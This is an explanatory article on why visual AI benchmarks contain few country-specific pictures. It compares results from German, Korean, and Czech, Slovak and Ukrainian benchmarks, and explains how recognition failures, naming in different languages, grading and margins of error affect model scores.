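# Country-specific images in visual benchmarks

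## What makes a picture country-specific, and why common benchmarks contain few of them

A visual benchmark is a fixed set of pictures and questions that researchers use to score AI models. Most current ones test vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Some of the questions ask what or whom a picture shows, and the score then depends heavily on the choice of subjects. A country-specific picture shows a subject that is widely known in one country but mostly unknown elsewhere, such as the German pop singer Helene Fischer. An international picture shows a subject known in many countries, such as Beyoncé or the Eiffel Tower. Widely used benchmarks contain many international pictures and few country-specific ones, so a model can score well and still be unable to name a singer whom millions of Germans would recognise.

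A picture is country-specific if its subject is known mainly to people in that country. The Eiffel Tower is in France, but it is known worldwide, so a picture of it doesn't qualify. The line is not sharp, because fame comes in degrees, and benchmark builders often draw it by their own judgement. A stricter method is to ask residents of the country the benchmark's questions. Their score, the human baseline, shows whether the subjects are well known there.

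### From a picture to a name

Vision-language models usually have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that record its visual features. A small connecting network, the projector, converts those numbers into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the question and writes an answer piece by piece. *VARCO-VISION* (Ju, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, a model for Korean and English. Ju's team started from an existing image encoder and language model, and at first trained only the projector, on pictures paired with captions. In later stages they trained the whole model on tasks such as describing scenes, reading text in images and following instructions.

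The model does not look names up, so it can name a face only if training has linked that face to that name. Most of these links come from captioned pictures. The web has far more captioned pictures of Beyoncé than of a Slovak television presenter, and most of the presenter's captions are in Slovak. Researchers call the many subjects that each appear rarely in training data the long tail. For a model that learned mainly from English material, most country-specific subjects probably belong there.

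If a photograph contains a caption or shows a brand name on a packet, a model can read the answer without recognizing what is pictured. For this reason, De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) cropped added labels and captions out of the photographs in *Tanawpamana*, a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, before testing any model.

### Kinds of things and particular things

Category-level recognition means saying what kind of thing a picture shows, while entity-level recognition means naming the particular thing. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023), which introduced the OVEN benchmark, illustrates the difference with "castle" and "Windsor Castle".

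Local knowledge matters mainly for identifying specific entities. A model whose training included no Slovak castles can still label one as a castle, because the building has walls and towers like castles elsewhere. To name the castle, the model must have learned about that particular building.

*Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* reports that visual question sets tend to stay at the category level in practice. Its benchmark, OVEN, attempted to go further by linking the labels of 14 existing datasets to English Wikipedia, so that a model has to pick the right entry from more than six million. This tests recognition of specific entities, but the pictures need not be local. The images come from earlier collections, and a subject without an English Wikipedia article cannot be a correct answer, however famous it is at home. *WikiCLIP* (2026) still reports results on OVEN, using a list of two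 million possible answers that also comes from English Wikipedia.

Geographic gaps do appear at the category level where the same kind of thing looks different from place to place, and researchers documented them before vision-language models were common. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined Open Images and ImageNet, two standard training collections of the time. They identified the country of origin of about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. Of these, more than 32% came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2% from India. In ImageNet, the American share was around 45%. They also asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms in these pictures as chain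 mail, a kind of armour.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted a system as correct if any of its top five guesses matched the item. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for items from the United States than for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. It was also about 10 points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500, so income may explain some of the gap between countries. Several systems gave a bar of soap in Nepal labels such as food, bread or cheese. DeVries and colleagues gave two main reasons. The common image collections held few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers had searched the web in English, which misses pictures tagged in other languages.

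Both studies tested categories such as "bridegroom" and "soap", not names. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabelled the same household photographs, gives the example of a straw mat filed under "bed". A model that doesn't recognise the mat as a bed has learned too narrow a range of beds, and more varied pictures of beds should help. To name a Nepali film star, however, a model must have learned which name goes with that particular face, and it can't learn this from pictures of other film stars.

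### What an international benchmark contains

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), presented as a broad test of vision-language models, shows what "well known" tends to mean in practice. Its April 2024 revision has 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. Student volunteers collected the questions, taking more than 80% of the material from the internet. One ability is celebrity recognition, which the paper defines as recognising "celebrities, landmarks, and well-known objects".

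One sample item shows Prince Harry and offers David Beckham, Prince Harry, Daniel Craig and Tom Hardy as options. Another shows Benedict Cumberbatch, with Idris Elba, Ed Sheeran and Harry Styles as the distractors (the wrong options in a multiple-choice question). All eight men are British, but people across the world know them from film, football, pop music or news about the royal family, so their pictures are not country-specific. In a third item the answer is Leonardo DiCaprio and the distractors are Steve Jobs, Jackie Chan and Elon Musk. The definition does not specify to whom a subject must be well known, and in these three items the collectors chose people who are famous worldwide, though three samples cannot show what every item in the category looks like.

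Translating such a benchmark does not change its pictures. Liu and colleagues also published a Chinese version, with questions and options translated by GPT-4 and checked by people. Proper nouns stayed in English, so the Prince Harry item has a Chinese question but the same photograph and the same four English names. Among models that scored at least 70% in English, the largest drop in Chinese was 2 points. This suggests that these models handle Chinese well, but it doesn't show whether they can recognise a Chinese actor.

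Ju and colleagues made the Korean benchmarks K-MMBench, K-SEED and K-MMStar by translating material from three English benchmarks, MMBench, SEED-Bench and MMStar, with GPT-4o and having annotators correct the output. They repaired some faulty MMStar questions but did not set out to replace the pictures with Korean ones. In *KRETA*, a later Korean benchmark, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) count 8,800 samples in the three sets and list the image source of all three as English.

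Scores on these sets mostly reflect how well a model handles Korean text. In the tests by Ju and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 81.7% on MMBench in English and 81.0% on the Korean version, while Pixtral-12B, a smaller open model, fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. Both versions draw on the same stock of pictures, so the drop reflects Pixtral's ability in Korean rather than its knowledge of Korea. The same team did alter the images in a fourth set of only 24 pictures, replacing English lettering with Korean, but this tests how well a model reads Korean.

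Kim and Jung (2025), in *KOFFVQA*, noted that these three translated sets were the only general-purpose Korean benchmarks then publicly available. Their own test of 275 questions has a subcategory for subjects that Korean speakers in particular know well, separate from its questions on famous places, artworks and people in general. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) mentions Korean drama scenes among items that need knowledge rarely found in English-centric datasets. Peinl and Tischler (2025) compared German with international pictures in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* and observed that most multilingual benchmarks vary the language of the text but not the country of the images.

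One likely reason common benchmarks contain few country-specific pictures is that translating a finished benchmark takes much less work than building a new one. Another is that suitable photographs can be hard to find. De Leon and colleagues wanted 15 photographs for each type of heritage site in each part of the Philippines, but for the southern region of Mindanao they did not reach that number for any type.

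### Four ways to fail on a local picture

When a model gives a wrong answer about a country-specific picture, the cause can lie in four different places.

A model may not recognise the subject. When it is shown a footballer followed in only one country, it may answer "a football player" or name someone more famous.

A model may recognise the subject of a picture but lack its name in the prompt language, the language of the question and the expected answer. The prompt language doesn't depend on the country the picture comes from, so one can ask about a German bird in English. When Peinl and Tischler asked Llama 3.2 Vision in German about a picture of a *Stockente*, it identified the bird correctly but gave its English name, "Mallard". Several of the models they tested identified animals far more often by their scientific or English names than by their German ones.

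A model may name the subject of a picture correctly but lack the fact that the question asks for. To answer "When was the church built?", it has to identify the church and then produce a date, and it can go wrong at either step. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) separates the two errors with a sequence of tests. The researchers first check that the model reliably recognises the subject, then ask the factual question about the picture. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the picture still in view and the subject's name in the question. They call the fact "unrecallable" if the model now answers correctly and "unknown" if it fails again. They add that these labels describe behaviour in the test and do not prove what the model's parameters contain.

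Finally, the model may refuse to answer, most often when asked who a person is. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, declined to identify Leonardo DiCaprio, saying that it could not identify real people in images. Liu and colleagues found that it refused in 1.8% of all attempts on MMBench, and that 74% of the questions it refused concerned celebrity recognition. For the three commercial models they examined, counting every refusal as correct would have raised the score by at most 2.4 points. The effect is small because celebrity recognition is only one of the 20 abilities MMBench tests. On a test that consists of faces, refusing to identify people could eliminate most of a model's score.

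All four count as wrong answers in an accuracy figure, although they need different fixes. More captioned pictures of local singers would help a model that does not recognise them, but not one that recognises them and declines to say so.

### How tests collect and score answers

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and Liu and colleagues noticed that models also tend to favour particular option letters. They therefore asked each question as many times as it has options, shifted the order each time, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. With four options, this cuts a blind guesser's chance of success from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. GPT-4V's score on the public part of MMBench dropped by 10.8 points under this rule, to 74.3%.

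The distractors also determine which level of recognition a question tests. De Leon and colleagues wrote easy and hard versions of most of their recognition questions. In the easy version, the distractors belong to other categories. A church might appear beside a bridge, a fort and a monument, so a model that knows only what churches look like can pick it out. In the hard version, all four options are churches, so the model has to recognize the specific church.

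An open-answer question requires the model to produce the name itself instead of choosing from options. This is closer to what a person with a photograph wants, and it leaves almost no room for lucky guesses. Open answers are harder to score, because a program that compares strings will reject "bicycle" if the reference answer is "bike". Scoring is even harder for local subjects that have several names or several spellings in Latin letters.

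Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that decides whether an open-ended answer matches the reference answer. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), the judge receives the subject's name, a short description of its type and its known aliases, and decides whether the answer settles on the right subject, a different specific one, or none. This distinguishes wrong names from answers that are too general, such as "a church".

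Kim and Jung list inconsistent grading and a tendency to favour answers from similar models as weaknesses of model judges. They try to limit both by giving the judge written criteria with a fixed number of points for each question. They also set the score to zero whenever the answer is not in Korean, even if the model correctly identifies, for example, a Korean palace.

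## Local and international pictures compared in one test: Germany and Korea

A low score on German pictures is hard to interpret without the same model's score on other pictures. Peinl and Tischler therefore tested the same models on German and international subjects, with the same graders and the same kind of question, and asked every question in both German and English. This helps to separate two causes of failure. A model that loses points on German pictures in both prompt languages probably does not recognise the subjects, while one that loses points only when the question is in German probably recognises them but lacks the German names.

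### What the German test contains

FactSightVQA has 710 German and 705 international pictures in six categories: animals, plants, celebrities, sights, cars and supermarket products. The German animals include the magpie, the chamois and the brown trout, while the international ones are mostly animals that people know from zoos, such as the gorilla and the Komodo dragon. The German celebrities include Helene Fischer, the politician Markus Söder, the footballer Toni Kroos and the television entertainer Stefan Raab. The international celebrities include Beyoncé, Mike Pence, Usain Bolt and Gal Gadot. Cologne Cathedral and the Brandenburg Gate are among the German sights, and Big Ben and the Golden Gate Bridge are among the international ones. The supermarket products include Rewe whipped cream in the German set and Dr Pepper in the international set.

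Peinl and Tischler took most of the pictures from public websites and avoided Wikipedia. For the international cars and plants, they reused two well-known research collections, Stanford Cars and Oxford Flowers. Models had to identify what each picture showed, giving the person's name, the make and model of the car, or the species of the animal. They had to produce the answer themselves, in the language of the question.

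The results cover fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They range in size from 2.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for Aquila-VL2 to 38 billion for InternVL 2.5. Most have between 7 and 13 billion, because the researchers wanted models that run on modest hardware. They tested the models in December 2024 and January 2025, and replaced Qwen2-VL when its successor came out on 26 January.

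Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, from a European, an American and a Chinese developer respectively, graded the answers. They graded by meaning, so answers did not lose points for phrasing or format. The three judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.992, where 1 means graders always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance.

The averages below cover all fourteen models and come from the study's full results table. The first three columns of figures also average over the two prompt languages. The last two show how many points the models gained when the question and answer were in English instead of German.

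| Category | German pictures (%) | International pictures (%) | Gap (points) | Gain from English, German pictures | Gain from English, international pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 6 | 62 | 56 | −1 | −1 |
| Sights | 48 | 89 | 41 | 0 | 5 |
| Animals | 26 | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Plants | 11 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Products | 93 | 95 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cars | 76 | 74 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Peinl and Tischler report an average picture effect of 13 points in favour of international images. This average depends on the mix of categories. Cars and products make up 252 of the 710 German pictures and show almost no gap, so a collection with more celebrities and fewer cars would have given a much larger figure. The paper's text also reports a picture gap of 15 points for animals and 20 for plants, but the scores in its table give about 7 for each. The text lists the best score on international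 celebrities as 88%, while the table lists 92.9%. The table is the better source because it contains the individual scores.

### Celebrities and sights

No model named more than 18.3% of the German celebrities. With English prompts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, named 92.9% of the international celebrities (92 of 99 pictures) and 17.2% of the German ones (about 26 of 153). With German prompts, it named 91.4% and 18.3%. The prompt language changed each score by at most 1.5 points, but the gap between international and German celebrities was more than 70 points in both languages. Helene Fischer's name is the same in English and German, so a model that recognised her could answer in either language.

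The other models did worse on the German faces than on the international ones. Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 84.8% on international celebrities and 9.4% on German ones with English prompts, and Pixtral 12B scored 80.8% and 6.5%. MiniCPM named about a quarter of the international celebrities and none of the German ones. Peinl and Tischler point out that the gap widens as models get better at international celebrities, because the German scores hardly rise. They do not count refusals separately, so some of the misses may be refusals. But a general reluctance to name people would also have lowered Qwen's score on Beyoncé, which was above 90%.

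For sights, unlike celebrities, the gap narrowed as the international score rose. Models that recognised fewer than 83% of the international sights did 54 points worse on German ones on average, and models that recognised 95% or more did 31 points worse. This contrast is partly arithmetic. A model that already recognises 95% of the international sights has almost no room to improve on them, so learning more buildings mostly raises its German score and narrows the gap. Scores on German celebrities stayed so close to zero that the gap could only grow with the international score.

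Pixtral was an exception among the weaker models, with a gap of about 20 points. LLaVA-OneVision and Aquila-VL2 had gaps of about 60.

These differences between models did not follow the rankings on popular benchmarks. On MMBench, the broad test that Liu and colleagues built, InternVL 2.5 38B scored 85.4% and Llama 3.2 Vision scored 72.2%. On German sights with English prompts, InternVL scored 50.0% and Llama 76.7%. Larger models did not always score higher either. Over the whole test, the 38-billion-parameter InternVL beat the 8-billion version by 6 points on average, but the 27-billion version of Ovis 1.6 scored 3 points below the 9-billion version.

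### Cars and products

Models named about three quarters of the cars from either country. The prompt language made no difference because car names are the same in German and English. Peinl and Tischler attribute the equal scores for the two countries' cars to the international car market. German manufacturers sell worldwide, and a Toyota RAV4 is as familiar in Germany as in the United States. However, the American half contains pickups such as the Ford F-150 and brands such as Buick that Germans rarely see, and the German half has small cars such as the Opel Corsa that are uncommon in the United States.

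Although the average difference was near zero, LLaVA-OneVision did 17 points better on the international cars, and Phi 3.5 Vision did 13 points better on the German ones.

Models scored highest on supermarket products because the answers are printed on the packets. The pictures come from online supermarkets, and the correct answer is the brand and product name shown on the front. A model that can read "Kinder Milch-Schnitte" can answer without knowing the snack. The category therefore tests reading, and the scores show that these models read German packaging about as well as English packaging.

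### Animals and plants: the species without its German name

With English prompts, Qwen 2.5 VL named German and international animals about equally well (56.8% and 56.6%). With German prompts, it named 25.8% of the German animals and 39.0% of the international ones. The pictures were the same, so the 31-point drop on German animals came from the language of the answer.

Across all fourteen models, German prompts lowered scores by about 16 points on both halves of the animal pictures. Plants were difficult in every condition. Llama had the best score on German plants, 31.1% with English prompts, and no model scored above 15.5% when it had to give the German name.

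Peinl and Tischler then checked the models' answers against scientific names, which are the same in every language. Prompted in German, Qwen gave the correct scientific name for 71.3% of the German animals and the correct German name for 25.8%. The figures were 60.7% and 28.1% for Llama 3.2 Vision, 52.5% and 20.6% for Pixtral, and 49.2% and 18.0% for the large InternVL. These models had evidently identified many animals that they could not name in German. Accuracy was nearly as high for English names as for scientific ones, with a difference of at most 14 points.

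The scientific names also change which half looks harder. All four of these models gave more correct scientific names for the German animals than for the international ones. Qwen reached 71.3% on the German animals, which include magpies, trout and chamois, and 52.0% on the international zoo animals. Local wildlife is therefore a poor comparison for local celebrities. Models may recognise European birds and mammals so well because these animals have scientific names and a long record of labelled photographs, which German television presenters lack.

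Not every model fits this account. Ovis 1.6 9B gave the German name about as often as the scientific one (37.7% against 37.0%) and came first on German animal names, even though it identified far fewer species than Qwen. PaliGemma 2 gave the correct scientific name for 1.0% of the German animals and the German name for 15.9%, so it would have seemed to recognise almost none of them in a test that accepted only scientific names. Both use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so their very different scores on scientific names must come from something else, presumably how their makers trained them on pictures.

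For German names, however, the underlying language model seems to matter a lot. When the prompt changed from English to German, the three models built on Gemma 2 lost between 20% and 38% of their score on German animals, while the four built on Qwen 2.5 lost between 55% and 77%. Each loss is a proportion of the model's own English score, which adjusts for some models recognising more animals than others. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, and the two groups differ in other ways.

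### Asking without the picture

The researchers tested the language explanation directly, using text without pictures. They took five examples from Llama, Aria and Pixtral in which the model had given the right scientific name but not the German one. They then asked for the German name given the scientific name, the German name given the English name, and the scientific name given the German name.

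When asked for the German name of the chaffinch, *Buchfink*, Llama answered *Goldammer* (yellowhammer) from the picture, *Trauerkehlchen* from the scientific name *Fringilla coelebs*, and *Gimpel* (bullfinch) from the English name. But when asked for the scientific name of the *Buchfink*, it correctly answered *Fringilla coelebs*. Similarly, it translated "mallard" as *Maulwasserente*, which is not a German word for any duck, but could give the scientific name for *Stockente*, the correct German name.

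No model got from the scientific name to the German one in any of the five cases. Pixtral got from the English name to the German one once, for the white wagtail. Three of the five answers were right in the opposite direction, from German to scientific. Understanding a rare German word in a question appears to be easier for a model than producing it.

Peinl and Tischler put the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, the language model on which Llama 3.2 Vision is built. It has no image encoder, yet it made the same mistakes. They conclude that the fault arises when developers train the language model, before any pictures are involved. The evidence for this is good for Llama but weaker for the other models, because Peinl and Tischler report no such check on the language models beneath them. Five examples chosen from known failures also cannot show how common the problem is.

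Two later studies of fish support the same conclusion with many more cases. *FishNet++* (2025) reports a text-only test on 35,133 marine species, in which Qwen2.5-VL had to convert common names to scientific names and back. It was right 3.6% of the time in each direction, and 40.0% of the time on the species in a standard American bird collection. The test did not involve German, so links between names can also be weak in English when the species are obscure enough.

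*IchthyoNoma* (Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol, 2026) tested BioCLIP2, a biology model, on 10,321 photographs of seven species of freshwater fish from Bangladesh, changing only the names it could choose from. BioCLIP2 converts a photograph and each candidate name into lists of numbers and picks the name whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. On the study's two photo collections, it chose correctly 72.4% and 64.6% of the time with English names, 70.0% and 68.9% with scientific names, and 35.8% and 37.6% with local names in Latin letters. With names in Bengali script, its accuracy averaged over the species, so that common fish did not dominate, was 14.2% and 14.3%, about what random guessing among seven options would give.

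A control qualifies the result. Jina CLIP v2, a general multilingual model, did somewhat better than guessing with Bengali names, at 21.9% and 16.4%, but far worse than BioCLIP2 with English ones. Although BioCLIP2 could recognize the fish and Jina CLIP v2 could process some Bengali, neither is much help in Bengali to a Bangladeshi user with a photograph of a *rui* (rohu in English). Wording mattered even among scientific names. Replacing *Catla catla* with its synonym *Gibelion catla* raised BioCLIP2's overall accuracy on one collection by 5 points.

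### How much weight the German gaps can bear

There are only 45 pictures of German sights, so each one counts for 2.2 points. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage *p* measured on *n* pictures is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 45 pictures, a score of 50% has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/45), or about 15 points in either direction. At 89% the margin is about 9 points. Qwen's gap on sights with English prompts, 88.9% against 96.8%, equals about four pictures and could easily be due to which pictures were chosen.

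The average gap on sights is 41 points, with scores of 48% on the 45 German pictures and 89% on the 47 international ones. This is well above the margin of about 17 points for a difference between samples of that size. Averaging over fourteen models adds less precision than one might expect, because all of them saw the same 45 German sights. If the collectors happened to choose obscure ones, every model's score would be lower. The same caution applies to animals, where the international score was higher in 27 of 28 comparisons. For a single model with average scores, the animal and plant gaps are both 7 points, within the margin of about 10. Qwen's gap on celebrities is 76 points, far above its margin of about 8.

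The study's design allows more than one explanation for a large gap. Peinl and Tischler did not match the German and international halves for fame. The international celebrities include some of the most famous people alive, while the people on the German list vary widely in fame. Toni Kroos won the World Cup and has fans around the world, so by a strict definition he is not country-specific, and neither are Cologne Cathedral and the Brandenburg Gate. Peinl and Tischler also say that they included some lesser-known subjects to balance the numbers, and that even Germans might not know all of them.

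This leaves open how much of the gap arises because the celebrities are German and how much because they are little known. A test would have to compare them with Americans who are equally little known outside their own country, such as regional politicians or game show hosts. If models did as badly on those Americans, the German gap would be one case of models doing poorly on little-known people. If they did much better, country would matter in addition to fame. To fix the problem, a developer needs to know which explanation is right.

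A human baseline would also help show what score to expect. If German residents named 95% of the celebrities, a model's 18% would be a drastic failure. If they named 60%, 18% would still be poor, but part of the shortfall would come from the choice of celebrities. The authors list the missing baseline as a limitation and suggest it for future work.

The local and international pictures also come from different sources. A model may have been trained on the exact pictures in a public research collection, along with their names, which could inflate its international score. The authors checked this only for celebrities. They compared results on 422 pictures of 211 people from Celeb1k, a public set, with results on the international celebrity pictures they had collected themselves. PaliGemma 2 recognised 63% of the people in the public set and 38% in the self-collected one, and with English prompts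 the difference was 35 points. MiniCPM and Qwen also did better on the public set, by 10 and 5 points. Other models did 18 to 28 points worse on it.

Overlap with that set therefore does not explain the celebrity gap in general, although it may have helped PaliGemma. The check is imperfect because the Celeb1k pictures are much smaller, 256 pixels square against an average of about 750, which could have lowered scores on them and hidden some effect of overlap. The self-collected pictures also came from the open web, as the authors acknowledge, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

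There was no such check for cars and plants. LLaVA-OneVision recognised about 95% of the international cars, which come from Stanford Cars, more than any other model did. It recognised only 78% of the German cars, and several models beat it there. This would be expected if its training data included the Stanford pictures, but it doesn't prove that it did. If it did, the true result for cars would favour the German pictures slightly more than the averages suggest.

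Grading also required judgement. Peinl and Tischler accepted "badger" for a European badger and, for insects, a family name such as "longhorn beetle", reasoning that ordinary people rarely know more. They did not accept "duck", "butterfly" or "fish". They admit that the line was subjective. This hardly affects the celebrity results, since an answer either names the right person or doesn't, but a stricter rule could shrink or widen a gap of 7 points between two sets of animals.

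The agreement of 0.992 between the judges does not show that they were right, since graders can share a mistake. The same three judge models also seem to have agreed less well on another test. In *VLM@school*, Peinl and Tischler (2025) used them on a new set of questions from German school subjects, then dropped Qwen's grades because they found it "overly critical". They also report that, however they worded the instructions, a judge was always too strict in some cases and too generous in others, so they wrote grading hints for individual questions. Open questions about school subjects leave more room for dispute than the name of a singer does, so the 0.992 figure may well be accurate for the original test.

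### Old scores and newer models

The FactSightVQA scores cover open models available in January 2025, most of them small. The authors did not test the commercial models of the time on their pictures. The paper includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for reference, with their scores on popular benchmarks. No one appears to have published FactSightVQA results for newer models, so it is unknown how far the German celebrity gap has closed since then.

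The school test of June 2025, which Peinl and Tischler describe as a continuation of the earlier work, includes newer models such as Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1. Its 2,038 questions concern 486 pictures from subjects such as physics, music and religion. But it does not separate German from international subjects, and it has no English version. The best model answered 43% of the questions correctly. Peinl and Tischler said they would need English questions to find out whether the German language explained this result, but they suspected that the cause was their strict removal of questions that a model could answer without seeing the picture.

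More recent evidence on species comes from *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 open-weight models. These included Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, successors of two models in the German study, as well as Llama 3.2 Vision and Pixtral. The models had to identify each organism at eight levels of biological classification. Accuracy was 72% for the phylum, one of the broadest groups, and 12% for the scientific name. Larger models were more accurate mainly on the broad groups. The paper also compares a score of 27% on scientific names for the general models with 54% for BioCLIP-2, the specialist model from the Bangladeshi fish study.

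This 12% and Qwen's 71% on German animals are not directly comparable, because the pictures were chosen differently. Rayeed and colleagues drew 10,000 pictures from each of ten groups of organisms, including mosses and spiders, and limited the number per species so that common ones would not dominate. The German set consists of animals that someone thought an ordinary person might know. Both results show that open models still have difficulty naming the particular species beyond familiar animals.

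The newer study cannot show whether models have learned German names, because its benchmark asks for common names only in English. Rayeed and colleagues took the names from a database that included some Swedish, Danish and Norwegian entries, and they converted these to English so that a correct English answer would not count as wrong. The benchmark has 1.86 million questions, and they call it the largest of its kind in biology.

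### Korea: two recognition scores

The Korean benchmark *KOFFVQA* makes a similar comparison on a much smaller scale and includes large commercial models. Most of Kim and Jung's questions test other skills, such as reading Korean text, tables and charts, but two subcategories test recognition, one general and one Korean.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger relative of the best model in the German study, scored 90 out of 100 on general recognition and 45 on Korean recognition. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 90 and 85. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro did better on Korean subjects, scoring 90 on them and 80 on general ones. Vision-language models therefore do not always do worse on local pictures.

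General weakness in Korean is unlikely to explain Qwen's low score, because both *KOFFVQA* subcategories accept only Korean answers and Qwen scored 90 on the general one. Qwen may have recognised the Korean subjects without knowing their Korean names, as happened with the German birds, or it may not have recognised them at all. The two scores fit either explanation, and *KOFFVQA* is only in Korean, so it has no English condition to distinguish them.

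The scores are also based on very few questions. The overall scores that Kim and Jung report are consistent with each of the two recognition subcategories having only 10 of the 275 questions. If so, each question is worth 10 points, and scores such as 45 and 85 are possible because the written grading criteria allow part marks. GPT-4o's 5-point drop would then equal half a question, and Gemini's advantage on Korean subjects would equal one question.

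Qwen's 45-point drop amounts to between four and five questions. The formula used above for the German sights gives a margin of error of about 30 points for a score near 50% on ten questions, although it is crude for so few questions and part marks would reduce the margin somewhat. Qwen probably did know the Korean subjects less well than the general ones, but ten other Korean subjects could have given a gap of 20 points or of 60.

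Grading errors are about as large as the smaller differences. Kim and Jung argue that fixed criteria let even a small open model grade reliably, and they found that their judge was correct about 89% of the time, or roughly one wrong grade in ten questions. One such error could account for all of GPT-4o's drop or for Gemini's apparent advantage on Korean subjects.

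## Open questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian pictures

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl et al., 2025) has far more local pictures than *KOFFVQA*. It contains 1,097 picture questions and 2,807 text questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, all requiring open answers. Native speakers graded thousands of the answers by hand. Because the benchmark has no international pictures, it cannot measure how far models fall below their usual level, as the German study does.

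### From a Wikipedia page to a question

Twenty-six native speakers wrote the questions. All were university students who had grown up in the country they wrote about and now lived in the Czech Republic. A web tool showed them random pages from the Wikipedia in their own language, limited to pages that existed in no other language or described something located in the country. This left 123,000 Czech pages, about a fifth of the Czech Wikipedia.

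Writers could skip a page or follow links out of the starting pool, and only 21% of the Czech picture questions, 18% of the Ukrainian ones and 15% of the Slovak ones come from a page in the pool. The other pages presumably exist in at least one more language, so the typical subject is less obscure than the pool suggests.

Question writers were told to choose facts that people in the country commonly know and almost nobody abroad does. A fact counted as commonly known if the writers judged that at least 10,000 people knew it, which is only about one Czech in a thousand. Many questions meet this threshold easily, such as one about the name of Kyiv's main street, but a question could meet it even if most residents didn't know the answer. Libovický and colleagues report no human baseline that would show how often this happens.

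For each fact, the writer composed a question and an answer in their own language and translated both into English. If the page had a photograph, the tool's instructions encouraged a second question about the picture. Members of the research team then checked everything and rejected questions that were about globally known facts, too obscure, unclearly worded or contained errors. They corrected 8% of the items and discarded 22%.

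Based on the published counts before and after this check, the team dropped 34% of the picture questions, compared with 16% of the text questions. For Ukraine, it dropped 337 of 740 picture questions, or 46%. Many picture questions may have failed because a good one has to be about something that is both locally famous and identifiable from one photograph.

### What the pictures show

One Czech item shows the protest singer Karel Kryl and asks for his name. A Slovak item shows the Demänovská Ice Cave and asks which Slovak cave it is. A Ukrainian item shows Hetman Pavlo Skoropadskyi, who ruled Ukraine in 1918, and asks who he is.

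These three test only entity-level recognition. Other items need a further fact. To answer "Who built the famous Czech castle in the picture?", a model has to recognise the castle and know that Charles IV built it, although Charles IV is a good guess for any famous Czech castle. A few items are closer to the category level, such as a plate of *bryndzové halušky*, Slovak potato dumplings with sheep's cheese. Some subjects are also known abroad. The answer to one Slovak question is Miloslav Mečíř, a former tennis player who won the Olympic title in 1988.

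Most of the pictures are portraits or views of buildings and towns, and fewer show nature, food or technology. A language model sorted the questions by topic and classed 60% of the Czech picture questions, 50% of the Slovak ones and 39% of the Ukrainian ones as geography.

### GPT-5 on text and picture questions

Libovický and colleagues split each country's questions into a development half, with published answers, and a test half. The first versions of the study covered only open-weight models. A later revision added commercial ones, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5. The study tested GPT-5 on the test half, with questions and answers in the local language.

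| Country and language | Text questions correct (%) | Picture questions correct (%) | Difference (points) | Number of picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, in Czech | 83.1 | 46.5 | 36.6 | 230 |
| Slovakia, in Slovak | 73.3 | 44.2 | 29.1 | 120 |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 73.2 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 199 |

The margins of error on the picture scores are about 6 points for Czechia, 9 for Slovakia and 7 for Ukraine. The scores are not a reliable ranking of how well GPT-5 knows the three countries, because different people wrote each country's questions and may have aimed at different levels of difficulty.

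Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, was the best of the five open models on pictures. On the development half, a model judge marked 15% of its answers correct for Czech pictures, 19% for Slovak and 25% for Ukrainian, again in the local languages. GPT-5 scored about three times as high on Czech pictures, though on a different half of the collection. The German study tested only open models on its pictures, so the *CUS-QA* result is a reason to doubt that larger systems would score as low on them.

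The organisers host the test on Codabench, a public website for running benchmarks. Anyone can download the questions without the answers and upload a model's replies, which the site scores by language and question type. No results for models released in 2026 appear to be public, so it is unclear how much of the remaining picture gap newer systems have closed.

### Why the difference is not the cost of the picture

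The text and picture questions ask different things about different subjects, so the 37-point gap for Czechia can't be attributed solely to GPT-5 having to recognise a subject instead of reading its name. For example, one text question asks in which year the Battle of White Mountain took place, but no picture question asks for that date beside a painting of the battle.

The mix of topics also differs between the text and picture questions, though this probably doesn't explain the gap. Geography makes up 39% of the Czech text questions and 60% of the picture questions, and it was the easier topic in text. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model on text, gave fully satisfactory answers to 65% of the Czech geography questions and 41% of the culture questions. If pictures added no difficulty, models should therefore have scored slightly higher on the Czech picture questions than on the text ones.

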